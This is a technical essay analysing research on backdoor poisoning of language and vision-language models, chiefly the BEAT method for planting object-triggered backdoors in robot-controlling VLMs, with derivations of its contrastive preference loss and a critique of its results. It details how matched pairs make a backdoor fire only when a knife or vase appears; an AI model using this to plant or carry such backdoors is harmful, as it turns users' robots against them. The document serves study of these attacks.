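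The experiment closest to a visual backdoor used a small network that reads handwritten digits. The researchers put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them 7. They also included correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. In effect, the network learned that low digits are 7s. After training, it read 83.5% of the digits 0 to 4 as 7 even without the patch, but only 9.8% of the other digits as 7 when they had it.

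Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the trigger removed the false activations on those digits. It also raised the share of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s that the network read as 7 from 9.8% to 60.5%, while at most 0.3% of them were misread without the patch. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered that share to 6.2%, so the improvement came from the contrast with patched images rather than the amount of clean data.

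### How close the match must be

Clean data helped most when it differed from the poisoned data only in the trigger and the unwanted behaviour. In the bird experiment, modern names for the same birds gave Qwen3-8B a persona rate of 60.1%, or 77.5% after the researchers corrected some errors in their list. Modern names for other birds gave 41.0%. General instruction data, such as questions about animals or history, had almost no effect.

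The rate of misaligned answers fell more gradually for gaming a scoring rule. It was 15.7% with clean answers to the same kind of task, 9.7% with one general instruction dataset and 6.0% with mathematical word problems. The 6.0% is about the same as the rate with poison alone. In the German experiment, replacing all the clean number lists with general instruction data reduced the rate to 0%. Replacing only half reduced it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who had written the new answers. Unrelated data can therefore weaken the contrast that matched examples provide, but it doesn't remove it.

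In earlier experiments reported by Clarke and colleagues, clean data nearly eliminated subliminal learning when it made up a quarter of the training set. Those experiments had no trigger to distinguish poisoned examples from clean ones, so the clean data contradicted the poisoned data.

### The regression model in small numbers

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. Let $t$ be the part of the behaviour that the model attributes to the task and $g$ the part that it attributes to the trigger, on a scale where 1 is the full behaviour. With $n_p$ poisoned examples and $n_c$ clean examples of the same task, training minimises

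$$n_p(1-t-g)^2 + n_c\,t^2 + a\,t^2 + c\,g^2.$$

The first term measures the error on poisoned examples, which contain both task and trigger and show the full behaviour. The second measures the error on clean examples, which contain the task but show none of it. The last two terms penalise changes from the original model. The crucial assumption is that $a$ is much smaller than $c$. A task, with its wording and format, is a much stronger feature of the input than a single name, so a smaller change in the model is enough to attach the behaviour to it. The solution is

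$$g = \frac{1}{1 + c/n_p + c/(a+n_c)}, \qquad t = \frac{c}{a+n_c}\,g.$$

Take $a = 1$ and $c = 20$:

| Poisoned examples | Clean examples | Attributed to the task, $t$ | Attributed to the trigger, $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 0.91 | 0.05 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 19 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 99 | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| 200 | 99 | 0.15 | 0.77 |

The value $t$ measures how strongly the behaviour appears on the same task without the trigger, so a high $t$ means false activations. The value $g$ measures how strongly the behaviour appears when the trigger is present in another task, so a low $g$ means missed activations. With poison alone, the model makes both errors, and a hundred times as much poison hardly changes that. Adding 99 clean examples to the original 20 multiplies $g$ by ten and divides $t$ by ten.

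Clean data can't raise $g$ above $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which is 0.5 for 20 poisoned examples and 0.91 for 200. This fits the finding that a backdoor needs a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data there is. With 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B learned to answer Michael in German from 500 poisoned examples but not from 400.

For clean data that matches less well, $q\,n_c$ replaces $n_c$ in the formulas, with $q$ between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (the same prompts without the trigger). If the total number of examples is fixed and large, $g$ is highest when the poisoned share is

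$$x^* = \frac{\sqrt q}{1+\sqrt q},$$

which is never more than half. This reproduces the rise and fall in the German experiment. The observed peaks at 30% and 35% imply a $q$ of only about 0.2 to 0.3, however, which is surprisingly low for clean lists with the same format as the poisoned ones.

With the researchers' illustrative constants ($a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$) and a perfect match, the 100,000 clean examples raise $g$ from 0.03 to 0.76. This resembles the observed rise from 0% to 72.0%, but it is only weak confirmation because $g$ measures the strength of a tendency, not a percentage of answers.

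Psychologists have studied the same ambiguity in animals. In the 1972 Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, when two signals appear together with food, a strong association between one signal and food limits what the animal learns about the other. Presenting the stronger signal without food weakens its association and allows the other signal's association to grow.

### Testing the explanation

Measurements inside Qwen3-8B support the idea that poison alone spreads the behaviour too widely and too weakly. The researchers found the direction in which an instruction to answer in German moves the model's internal state. Training a copy only on poisoned examples shifted its internal state 100 units in that direction for prompts mentioning Michael and 51 units for prompts with other names. Neither shift was large enough to produce German answers. In a copy trained on the mixture of poisoned and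 clean examples, the shift was 600 units for prompts mentioning Michael, while the shift for other names was almost at right angles to the German direction. This matches the prediction, but the comparison uses only one copy of each kind.

Other results contradict the regression model. It implies that poisoned examples alone can never tie the behaviour to the trigger, but with enough of them they did so in Gemma-3-4b-it, a smaller model. After training on 15,000 poisoned examples, Gemma never answered in German, but after 200,000 it always did so for Michael and never for anyone else. The regression model also predicts that more examples of both kinds will strengthen the backdoor. When a misaligned model wrote the number lists, 4,743 poisoned and 95,257 clean examples gave a rate of 70%, but 150,000 of each gave only 26%. The outcome also depended on the optimiser, which the regression model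 does not account for.

The researchers found no homeopathic effect with one dataset, which contained risky financial advice. Training on the poisoned examples alone made the model misbehave when the trigger was present. Clean data removed the misbehaviour on prompts without the trigger, even though it consisted of general instructions unrelated to finance. In one setting, the model gave misaligned answers to about half of the questions with the trigger and to no more than 5.4% without it.

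The same pattern held for the digits 0 to 4, which the network nearly always read as 7 when the patch was present, with or without clean data. There is therefore broader evidence that clean data reduces false activations than that it prevents missed ones. Reducing false activations also doesn't always require closely matched clean data.

### From text and digits to VLMs

Applying these findings to visual triggers in VLMs is an inference. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models on text alone and a digit classifier on images, all with supervised training rather than preference learning. The analogy is still reasonable because a knife in a robot's camera image may affect only a few visual tokens, while the room, the instruction and the action history make up the rest of the input. The model should then learn to associate the behaviour with the task more easily than with the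 knife.

In *BackdoorVLM*, a patch needed more poison than a word did, which fits this account. At a poison rate of 1%, there were about 200 poisoned examples among 20,000 clean ones. Under the regression model, when clean data is this plentiful, the number of poisoned examples limits the backdoor, and a weaker feature needs more of them. But nobody has fitted the regression model to VLM data, and it treats the trigger as one fixed feature. A knife looks different from different angles, and a VLM that fails to recognise it will miss activations however well matched the clean examples are.

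Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *Kerkoporta*, planted backdoors in two small Qwen3.5 models that served as coding agents, which handle longer tasks. They used plain SFT and paired the poisoned examples with trigger-free counterparts in which the agent carries on normally. They hypothesized that without these counterparts, the agent might associate the harmful action with the surrounding context. The FTR was zero in 11 of their 12 main conditions and 5% in the other. They report no comparable run without the counterparts, so it is unclear how much the counterparts contributed to the low FTR. Still, the results show that a backdoored agent can have a low FTR without being trained with a preference loss.

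This raises the question of whether the pairs or the preference loss matter more in an attack like BEAT. Consider a matched pair of scenes and, for simplicity, only two possible actions. If the model ignores the trigger, it gives the attacker's action the same probability $p$ in both scenes and the normal action $1-p$. The SFT loss for the pair is then

$$-\log p - \log(1-p),$$

which is never lower than 1.386. Preference training with reversed answers has the same floor for a model that ignores the difference between two images. Under either loss, the model can do better only by responding to the trigger, so the pairs themselves supply that incentive.

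A preference loss also directly penalizes the wrong action in each scene, which SFT does not. That difference could matter for a real VLM, which has many possible answers and may detect the trigger only weakly. To measure its effect, a researcher would have to train the same model on the same pairs with each loss.

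## Contrastive trigger learning, step by step

BEAT, which Zhan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, first uses SFT to teach a VLM both the user's tasks and the attacker's plan. It then applies a preference loss to matched scenes to teach the VLM when to switch from one to the other. As far as the researchers know, nobody had used preference learning for this purpose before.

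### From the user's goal to the attacker's

In Zhan and colleagues' threat model, the attacker controls the fine-tuning and releases the model, but needs no access to the robot after that. The user gives the instructions, the camera supplies the images, and the attack begins when a particular object comes into view.

In one of the two simulated environments, the trigger is a kitchen knife, and the attacker wants the robot to put it on the sofa. In the other, the trigger is a vase, and the attacker wants the robot to pick it up and drop it on the floor. The user's instruction stays the same throughout and asks for neither action.

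A policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability. The ideal backdoored agent follows one policy before the trigger appears and another afterwards:

$$\text{policy at step } t = \begin{cases} \pi^{\text{attack}} & \text{if } t \ge \hat t, \\ \pi^{\text{benign}} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The trigger step $\hat t$ is the first step at which the object is visible. Both policies use the same inputs as before: the instruction $q$, the text record $h_t$ and the current camera frame $v_t$. If the object never appears, the agent follows the benign policy to the end.

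Suppose the knife first comes into view at step 5. The agent should work normally in steps 0 to 4 and pursue the attacker's goal from step 5 onwards, even if it has turned towards the sofa by step 8 and the knife is no longer in view.

A real model has to approximate this switch from $q$, $h_t$ and $v_t$ alone, because it is not given $\hat t$. At step 5, the record contains only ordinary actions, so only the frame shows that anything should change. At step 6, the record also contains the first action of the attack, so the model can continue the plan from the text. Recognising the knife therefore matters most at the trigger step, and BEAT's matched pairs come from that step.

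### Why an object is a hard trigger

A trigger word produces nearly the same tokens every time, and a digital patch has the same pixels, usually in the same place. But *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021) showed that attacks trained with a fixed trigger, such as a patch, become far less effective when the trigger's position or appearance changes.

An object's appearance normally changes with angle and distance. A knife looks like a long shape from above and a thin line edge-on, and from across the room it covers only a few pixels. The project page for BEAT, *Visual Backdoor Attacks on MLLM Embodied Decision Making via Contrastive Trigger Learning* (2025), shows four different knives, two yellow vases and two blue ones. The model has to respond to every version of its trigger object without responding to the surface beneath it.

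Earlier research shows that objects can work as triggers under easier conditions. In face recognition, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) reports success rates above 95% for sunglasses and a bandana. But sunglasses always sit in the same place on a face and cover a good part of it. Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used objects such as a red balloon to make a VLM recommend sudden braking or acceleration. Zhan and colleagues say their own triggers vary more because a household robot moves around freely.

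VLMs also tend to underuse images. *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization* describes a test with 1,000 pairs of similar pictures, such as a dog and a cat. A model that used the pictures properly would assign a caption the highest probability when given the matching picture. The VLM in the test assigned captions the highest probability when given no picture, and the lowest when given the matching one.

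### Three kinds of training data

In BEAT's benign episodes, a robot completes ordinary household tasks without the trigger object present. These episodes preserve the abilities that make the model attractive to users. The attack episodes start with the user's task and switch to the attacker's plan when the object appears. From these episodes, BEAT trains on the part after the switch, which shows the attacker's plan in full.

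These two kinds of data don't solve the attribution problem. A benign example and an attack example can differ in the room, the task and the history as well as in the object. Most attack examples also don't require the model to detect the object. Successful attacks average nine steps, and in an attack of that length, the history already reveals the attack at eight of the steps.

The third kind of data, the contrastive pairs, supplies the missing comparison. Each pair has one instruction $q$, one history $h$ and two frames. The object is present in $v_+$ and absent from $v_-$. The two candidate actions are the same for both frames, but the preference between them flips:

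| Frame | Preferred action | Rejected action |
|---|---|---|
| $v_+$, with the object | $a_{\text{attack}}$ | $a_{\text{benign}}$ |
| $v_-$, without the object | $a_{\text{benign}}$ | $a_{\text{attack}}$ |

For example, the instruction might be to tidy the kitchen, and the record might show that the robot has walked to the counter and turned left. Both frames show a mug on the counter, and $v_+$ also shows a knife. The preferred action is to pick up the knife if it is present and the mug otherwise.

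The two halves share the instruction and history, so nothing in the text predicts which action is preferred. A rule such as "attack when tidying kitchens" or "attack after turning left" would choose the same action for both frames and be wrong about one of them. If the histories differed even slightly, for instance if the robot had always taken one more step when the knife was there, the model could learn to count steps and ignore the knife.

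The frames have to match for the same reason. As Deng and colleagues argue, a network tends to learn differences in style or background because they are easier to detect than the target detail.

This risk is greater for a backdoor than for ordinary visual training. Pairs that correct hallucinations each have their own right answers, so a model can't produce those answers just by detecting which picture was edited. In BEAT, the target response to every frame with the object is the start of the same plan, so anything else those frames have in common could become part of the trigger.

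One of BEAT's two environments contains an example of this. Its frames draw bounding boxes around objects, so the pairs there isolate the knife together with its box. Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that the boxes make the trigger easier to detect. They also ran experiments without boxes in the other environment.

Ni and colleagues had already paired each driving scene containing a trigger with a version without it, but trained on both with a supervised loss. The resulting model recommended the attacker's manoeuvre in only 0.3% to 1.1% of ordinary scenes, depending on the trigger object and the manoeuvre. A model trained without the trigger-free versions did so in 96.3% to 100% of ordinary scenes. Its ASR was also higher, at 98.4% to 100% instead of 65.2% to 83.3%, but a model that recommends the manoeuvre in nearly every scene will also do so when the trigger is present. The comparison shows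 that trigger-free examples are necessary, but not that they have to match the triggered scenes, because the second model was trained on no trigger-free scenes at all.

### Why BEAT needs two stages

In the first stage, SFT raises the probability of the recorded action at each step of the benign and attack episodes. Afterwards the model can perform both behaviours, but it may choose between them unreliably.

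*Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), a study of mathematical reasoning, suggests one reason. When the researchers trained Llama-2-70B-Chat, a text model, on correct solutions to school maths problems, the probability of incorrect solutions rose along with that of correct ones and stayed close to it. When they used a preference loss with an added likelihood term, correct solutions became more likely and incorrect ones less likely. After one round of this training, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 65.2% after SFT on its own correct solutions.

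A comparison like this would show what the preference loss adds to BEAT, although this one concerns text and has no trigger. A robot's normal action and the attacker's action may also be very similar, since both are short commands in the same format. If so, SFT on one could easily raise the probability of the other.

In the second stage (CTL), Zhan and colleagues freeze the SFT model as the reference model and train a new copy of it, mainly on the contrastive pairs. The pairs contain the first action of the attack but none of the later ones, so the model cannot learn the whole plan from them. CTL adjusts how the model chooses between two behaviours it must already know.

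An attacker who uses a provider's fine-tuning service may not be able to run this stage. When Zhan and colleagues did their experiments, OpenAI's service did not offer DPO with images, so they trained GPT-4o with SFT only.

### The objective, term by term

For a frame $v$ with preferred action $a^w$ and rejected action $a^l$, the CTL loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(a^w) - \rho_\theta(a^l)]\big)}_{\text{preference}} \; \underbrace{-\;\alpha\,\frac{\log \pi_\theta(a^w \mid q,h,v)}{|a^w|}}_{\text{likelihood}}, \qquad \rho_\theta(a) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid q,h,v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid q,h,v)}.$$

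The first term is the DPO loss with actions as the answers. Each comparison is between two actions for the same frame, so CTL avoids the leftover term that arises in mDPO.

The log-ratios measure change since SFT, so a lower loss does not always mean that the model favours the right action. Suppose only two actions are possible and the SFT model, seeing no knife, gives the attacker's action a probability of 80%. If CTL moves the margin by 1 in favour of the normal action, the preference loss falls from 0.693 to 0.644 with $\beta = 0.1$, but the attacker's action still has a probability of about 60%. The normal action becomes more likely only when the margin exceeds 1.39.

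The second term is a likelihood anchor with weight $\alpha$. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that this kind of term keeps the preferred text likely in absolute terms, not only more likely than the rejected text. Dividing by $|a^w|$, the number of tokens in the preferred reply, keeps long replies from counting more than short ones.

Zhan and colleagues took the combination of DPO and a likelihood term from Pang and colleagues, who had found that under plain DPO, the probability of correct solutions fell during training even as the margin over incorrect ones grew. With the likelihood term, that probability rose, and accuracy reached 73.1%, against 61.8% for plain DPO on the same pairs.

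The anchor in mDPO compares the preferred answer's probability with its probability under the reference model, and its effect fades once the answer is well above that original probability. The likelihood term in CTL has no such reference point, so it keeps raising the probability until the preferred answer is certain.

CTL also includes ordinary examples from the first stage. It uses the recorded action as both the preferred and the rejected action, so the margin is always zero and the preference term stays at 0.693, with no effect on the weights. Only the likelihood term affects training on these examples, so the second stage continues SFT on them, which helps the model retain what it learned in the first stage.

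### Why a pair needs both halves

The role of the matched frames follows from a short derivation based on the published objective. Zhan and colleagues do not give it themselves. For any frame $v$, let

$$d(v) = \rho_\theta(a_{\text{attack}}) - \rho_\theta(a_{\text{benign}}).$$

This is how far CTL has shifted the model towards the attacker's action in that frame, compared with the SFT model. The attacker's action is preferred in $v_+$ and rejected in $v_-$, so the two preference losses add up to

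$$\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta d(v_+)}\big) + \log\big(1 + e^{\beta d(v_-)}\big).$$

If the shift ignores the image, $d$ has the same value in both frames, and the sum has the same floor as any preference loss with reversed answers. Multiplying out the two brackets shows why:

$$\log\big(2 + e^{\beta d} + e^{-\beta d}\big) \;\ge\; \log 4 = 2\ln 2 \approx 1.386,$$

because $e^x + e^{-x}$ is never less than 2. The minimum occurs at $d = 0$, where training starts.

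The following values use $\beta = 0.1$.

| Shift with the object | Shift without it | Loss with the object | Loss without it | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| +50 | +50 | 0.007 | 5.007 | 5.013 |
| +20 | 0 | 0.127 | 0.693 | 0.820 |
| +30 | −10 | 0.049 | 0.313 | 0.362 |
| +20 | −20 | 0.127 | 0.127 | 0.254 |

The second row shows how training could fail if an attacker used only frames with the object. The loss on those frames is almost zero, but the model has moved just as strongly towards the attack when the object is absent. If the attacker used only frames without the object, the model could reach a loss near zero by never producing the attack behaviour, even when the object is present.

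The last two rows have the same gap of 40 between the shifts, but the sum is lower when the gap is split evenly. In general, for a gap $g = d(v_+) - d(v_-)$,

$$\text{sum} \;\ge\; 2\log\big(1 + e^{-\beta g/2}\big).$$

The model can lower this limit only by widening the difference between its responses to the two frames. A shift of 20 multiplies the odds between the two actions by about 485 million. Unless the SFT model was extremely biased, the choice on such a pair is then practically certain, even though the sum is still 0.254.

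The same effect is visible in the gradient at the start of training. For the two preference terms together, it is

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\big[\nabla_\theta d(v_+) - \nabla_\theta d(v_-)\big].$$

If a change in the weights would make the attack more likely by the same amount in both frames, the two frames push that change equally in opposite directions, and the pushes cancel. Training therefore acts only on the part of the model's response that depends on the difference between the frames. In well-matched pairs, the frames differ only in whether the object is present.

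The SFT model has usually learned some response to the object already, and the reference model preserves it. Suppose the SFT model's log-odds for the attacker's action are 10 higher with the knife than without it. If CTL produced a model that ignored the image, this response would disappear, $g$ would be −10, and the sum could not fall below 1.948, which is worse than if CTL had left the model unchanged.

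### Behaviour the objective does not guarantee

These limits all apply to the frames used in training. The pairs contrast a counter that has a knife on it with the same counter without the knife, but they don't contrast a knife with a spatula. A model that attacks whenever a long, shiny object is in view could reach the same low loss as one that recognises knives. Such errors would produce false activations. In face recognition, *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* reports that when backdoored models misread photographs without the trigger, they often output the attacker's target identity.

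The formal definition treats a frame as either containing the trigger or not, but a vase may be mostly hidden behind a chair. If the vision encoder produces almost the same vectors for that frame and the one without the vase, the language model can barely tell them apart, and the sum for that pair stays close to 1.386 or above. A low average can hide such pairs. If nine pairs in ten reach 0.254 and the tenth stays at 1.386, the average is still only 0.367.

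Matched pairs also leave some uncertainty about whether the surroundings are part of the trigger. A kitchen counter alone can't be the trigger, since it appears in both frames, but a knife on a counter could be. A model that learned this combination would fit the training pairs perfectly and ignore a knife lying on a lawn. Zhan and colleagues placed knives only in realistic indoor positions during training, so they had to test unusual places separately.

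The pairs contain equally little information about what happens after the trigger step. Once the agent has begun the attack, it still has to find its way, grasp the object and recover from failed movements. It learns those skills from the first-stage episodes.

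## What the BEAT experiments found

Zhan and colleagues tested BEAT on two benchmarks in which a VLM controls a simulated household robot. On both benchmarks and with both open models, adding CTL after SFT raised the ASR by 12 to 30 percentage points and nearly eliminated false activations. The preference loss may not have caused these changes, because the SFT-only models were never trained on the matched pairs.

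### Benchmarks and measures

In VAB-OmniGibson, the robot chooses from 20 fairly basic actions, such as grasping an object or turning left. Each camera frame has numbered boxes around the relevant objects, and the model refers to an object by its number. The trigger is the kitchen knife, and carrying it to the sofa usually takes at least six steps.

EB-ALFRED runs in a different simulator, offers eight broader skills, such as finding or picking up an object, and draws no boxes. Its trigger is the vase. The benchmark normally lets a model produce a whole sequence of actions at once, but Zhan and colleagues made the model choose one action at a time so that the attack had to control a series of decisions rather than a single output.

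The BEAT experiments used two small open VLMs, Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, and OpenAI's closed model GPT-4o. Each benchmark had 100 test scenarios without the trigger and 100 with it. None of these scenarios appeared in training, although some combined a new task with a scene that did.

The benign success rate is the share of trigger-free scenarios in which the robot completes the user's task. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger scenarios in which the robot achieves the attacker's goal, judged by the final state of the simulated home. Picking up the knife without reaching the sofa therefore counts as a failure.

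The FTR is the share of trigger-free episodes in which the model activates its backdoor reasoning. One false activation in any frame is enough for an episode to count. The models write out some reasoning before they act, and the backdoored ones mention a "KNIFE law" when they activate, so anyone who read the robot's log would notice this particular backdoor.

The triggering F1 score measures whether the robot starts the attack at the right moment. It combines precision, the share of activations that are correct, with recall, the share of trigger steps at which the robot does activate:

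$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of correct activations, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of missed ones. A model that attacks exactly when the trigger is present has an F1 of 1. A model that always attacks still has an F1 of 0.667 on a test with equal numbers of cases with and without the trigger, because its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.5.

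### SFT alone and SFT followed by CTL

In the table, the figure before each arrow is for a model trained with SFT alone on ordinary and attack episodes, and the figure after it is for full BEAT. The third column gives the success rate of the same VLM after SFT on ordinary episodes only, without a backdoor. All figures except F1 are percentages.

| Model | Benchmark | Benign success, no backdoor | Benign success, backdoored | ASR | F1 |
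|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | VAB-OmniGibson | 17 | 10 → 18 | 47.6 → 77.9 | 0.713 → 0.923 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | EB-ALFRED | 32 | 17 → 34 | 40.2 → 59.2 | 0.667 → 0.721 |
| InternVL3-8B | VAB-OmniGibson | 19 | 11 → 23 | 46.5 → 74.1 | 0.562 → 0.951 |
| InternVL3-8B | EB-ALFRED | 24 | 16 → 26 | 69.0 → 80.8 | 0.655 → 0.872 |
| GPT-4o | VAB-OmniGibson | 27 | 23 (SFT only) | 32.4 (SFT only) | 0.517 (SFT only) |
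| GPT-4o | EB-ALFRED | 36 | 14 (SFT only) | 55.8 (SFT only) | 0.663 (SFT only) |

The paper's claim of "up to 80%" comes from the highest ASR, 80.8%, which InternVL3 reached on EB-ALFRED. In that setting, CTL changed the FTR more than the ASR. With SFT alone, InternVL3 already achieved the attacker's goal in 69.0% of the scenarios with a vase, but the backdoor also activated in 81.3% of the episodes without one. CTL reduced this FTR to zero. Full BEAT had an FTR near zero with both open models on both benchmarks.

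Only one of the six models trained with SFT alone had an F1 score above 0.667. The other five had learned the trigger poorly, but they did not necessarily attack everywhere, since missed activations also lower F1.

The BEAT paper also reports that CTL improves the accuracy of backdoor activation by up to 39% when attack data is limited. The figure is the rise in InternVL3's F1 on VAB-OmniGibson from 0.562 to 0.951, a gain of 0.389, or 69% of the starting value. F1 is not the same as accuracy, and this result comes from the main comparison, not from the tests with limited attack data, which used Qwen2-VL.

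False activations help explain why SFT alone also hurt ordinary performance, since a robot looking for a vase isn't working on its assigned task. But a false activation can't always have ruined the task. InternVL3 avoided false activation in only about 19% of trigger-free episodes on EB-ALFRED, yet completed 16% of the tasks. If every false activation had led to failure, the model would have had to succeed in about 84% of the unaffected episodes, although without a backdoor it completes only 24% of tasks. The robot probably sometimes found no vase to pick up and returned to its task.

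### Which differences are larger than chance

Benign success is low in every row. The best backdoored model completed about a third of its ordinary tasks, and Qwen2-VL with full BEAT was more than four times as successful at the attacker's task on VAB-OmniGibson as at the user's. That gap is less surprising given that the attacker always wants the same thing, while the 100 trigger-free scenarios on that benchmark contain 39 different tasks. But under the threat model, users adopt the checkpoint because it works well, and few people would want a robot that fails at four out of five tasks. These models look good only compared with other small VLMs of the time. Qwen2-VL completed no tasks on either benchmark before fine-tuning.

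Zhan and colleagues report that full BEAT surpasses the model without a backdoor, and that CTL can even improve ordinary performance. With 100 scenarios per figure, the data can't support that. The standard error of the difference between two success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ independent cases, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

For Qwen2-VL on VAB-OmniGibson, 17% against 18% gives

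$$\sqrt{\frac{0.17 \times 0.83}{100} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.82}{100}} \approx 0.054,$$

or 5.4 percentage points. The observed gap of one point is less than a fifth of that, and a 95% confidence interval for it runs from about −10 to +12 points. Pooling the four rows for the open models gives 92 successes in 400 without a backdoor and 101 in 400 with full BEAT. The difference is 2.3 points with a standard error of 3.0. A reasonable reading is that BEAT did no visible harm to ordinary performance, though a loss of a few points could have gone unnoticed.

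The evidence that SFT alone harms performance is much clearer. The pooled success rate was 13.5% with SFT alone and 25.3% with full BEAT, a gap of about four standard errors.

Most of the gains in ASR are also unlikely to be due to chance. Qwen2-VL's rise from 47.6% to 77.9% is nearly five times its standard error of 6.5 points. The evidence is weakest for the row with the highest ASR, where the gain of 11.8 points has a standard error of 6.1 points and a 95% interval that just reaches zero. An FTR of zero is also uncertain, because even if the true rate were 3%, 100 episodes would contain no false activations about one time in twenty.

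These calculations are approximate. Several of the reported rates, including 47.6%, are impossible with exactly 100 cases, so either the number of cases was different or the figures are averages. The scenarios are also not fully independent. The 100 with a knife share seven scenes and 18 knife positions, and a robot that misses the knife in one position may well miss it there every time. If each position counts as only one independent case, which is a pessimistic assumption, the standard error for Qwen2-VL's gain grows to about 15 points, and the gain is still twice that. Both versions of a model faced the same scenarios, though, which makes the comparison more precise than the formula assumes. These calculations don't account for variation between training runs.

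### The missing control

Full BEAT follows SFT with a second stage that adds matched pairs, more training and a preference term in the loss. Any of these could have produced the improvement over SFT alone.

A control for the preference term would give the SFT model the same pairs and the same amount of extra training, but without that term. Dropping the term from CTL's loss would produce this control, because the loss also contains a likelihood term that rewards the right action in each frame. The models trained with SFT alone received neither the pairs nor the second stage.

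Other studies suggest that the pairs account for much of the drop in false activations. Ni and colleagues' driving model and Syros and colleagues' coding agents rarely activated falsely after supervised training with trigger-free counterparts, so SFT on BEAT's pairs might also have reduced false activations.

The rise in ASR is harder to attribute to the pairs alone. Under supervised training, counterexamples sometimes weaken a backdoor, as they did with LLaVA in *BackdoorVLM*. In BEAT, the ASR went up while the FTR went down, which is the intended effect of a loss that pushes the two actions apart in each frame. But CTL also gives the model extra practice at the trigger step, the one point where it has to abandon the user's task, and that practice could raise the ASR under any loss. In the first-stage attack data, the trigger step makes up only about a tenth of the examples on VAB-OmniGibson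 and a little under half on EB-ALFRED.

Zhan and colleagues tuned the amount of attack data separately for different models and benchmarks, which also complicates the comparison. If they chose the amount that suited full BEAT, the results may understate how well SFT alone can perform. However, in runs with Qwen2-VL on VAB-OmniGibson, CTL improved both benign success and ASR at every amount they tried, so the choice of amount can't explain why full BEAT did better than SFT alone.

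CTL's gain was largest when attack data was scarcest. With a tenth as much attack data as ordinary data, CTL raised the ASR to more than five times that of SFT alone, which must therefore have been below 20%. A small set of demonstrations can thus be enough for an attacker if matched pairs accompany it. The result doesn't show that the preference loss needs less data than SFT would on the same pairs.

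### CTL without the first stage

Zhan and colleagues also trained models with CTL alone, skipping the first stage. These models activated almost perfectly, with F1 scores between 0.985 and 0.993, higher than those of full BEAT, but they completed only 3% to 4% of their ordinary tasks.

This supports the division of labour between the two stages. The matched pairs contain enough information to teach the model a precise switch, even if it hasn't practised the attack beforehand. The model still needs general competence, which it gets from the ordinary episodes in the first stage. Without that competence, the robot would attract no users, however precise its backdoor.

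Full BEAT's slightly lower F1 may be due to errors that remain from the first stage. SFT alone caused InternVL3 to detect vases that weren't there, and CTL has to correct this when it starts from the SFT model. Nobody has tested this explanation.

### From activation to a completed attack

A model can recognise the trigger and start the attack but still fail to finish it. On VAB-OmniGibson, InternVL3 had an F1 of 0.951 for backdoor activation and an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.1%.

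A rough calculation separates the two steps. If there are no false activations, precision is 1 and recall follows from the F1 score:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{F_1}{2 - F_1}.$$

InternVL3's recall on VAB-OmniGibson works out to 0.907, so it started the attack on time in about 91% of cases. It completed the attack in 74% of cases, or roughly four times out of five once it had started. Qwen2-VL completed the attack an estimated nine times out of ten once it had started.

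On EB-ALFRED, by contrast, ASR is slightly higher than the recall given by the formula, at 80.8% versus 77% for InternVL3 and 59.2% versus 56% for Qwen2-VL. Unless the two measures cover different cases, some attacks must have succeeded even though the model missed the exact trigger step. An attack that starts late can still count as a success because ASR depends only on the final state of the home, whereas F1 depends on when the backdoor activates.

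The researchers' analysis of failures fits this pattern. On VAB-OmniGibson, robots that had started the attack got lost, faced the wrong way or failed to grasp the knife, and often recovered badly from a failed movement. On EB-ALFRED, most failed attacks never began. The vase could be small or partly hidden, with no bounding box to mark it. The right first action also varied, because a robot already holding something had to put it down before picking up the vase.

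The boxes probably raise F1 considerably. With full BEAT, F1 was 0.923 and 0.951 on the benchmark that has them, and 0.721 and 0.872 on EB-ALFRED, which doesn't. The two benchmarks also differ in the trigger, the actions and the simulator, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the boxes. Images from a robot's camera don't normally have numbered boxes around objects, so the EB-ALFRED figures are the better guide to what a VLM can do with an unmarked object. They are high enough to make the attack a realistic concern.

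All of these tests took place in simulation. A real kitchen adds glare, motion blur, clutter and objects that no simulator contains, and a physical robot can fail to grasp an object for reasons unrelated to its VLM. Zhan and colleagues list reproducibility, cost and safety among their reasons for using simulation. Their evidence is about the model's decisions and doesn't yet show that a physical robot would carry out the attack at similar rates.

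### Unusual places and a reworded prompt

In training and the main tests, knives appeared only in plausible places, such as kitchen and living-room tables. Zhan and colleagues therefore built five more scenes with knives in places such as a bathroom, garden, supermarket and garage. Across 27 tasks, the backdoor activated 92.3% of the time.

That is good evidence that the model had not learned to respond only to a knife in its usual surroundings, but the sample is small. No whole number out of 27 gives 92.3%, but 24 out of 26 does, and a 95% interval for 24 out of 26 runs from about 76% to 98%. The figure also counts activations, not completed attacks, and the knives came with the benchmark's usual boxes. The FTR in the same garden and garage without a knife would show whether strange surroundings alone activate the backdoor, but BEAT doesn't report it.

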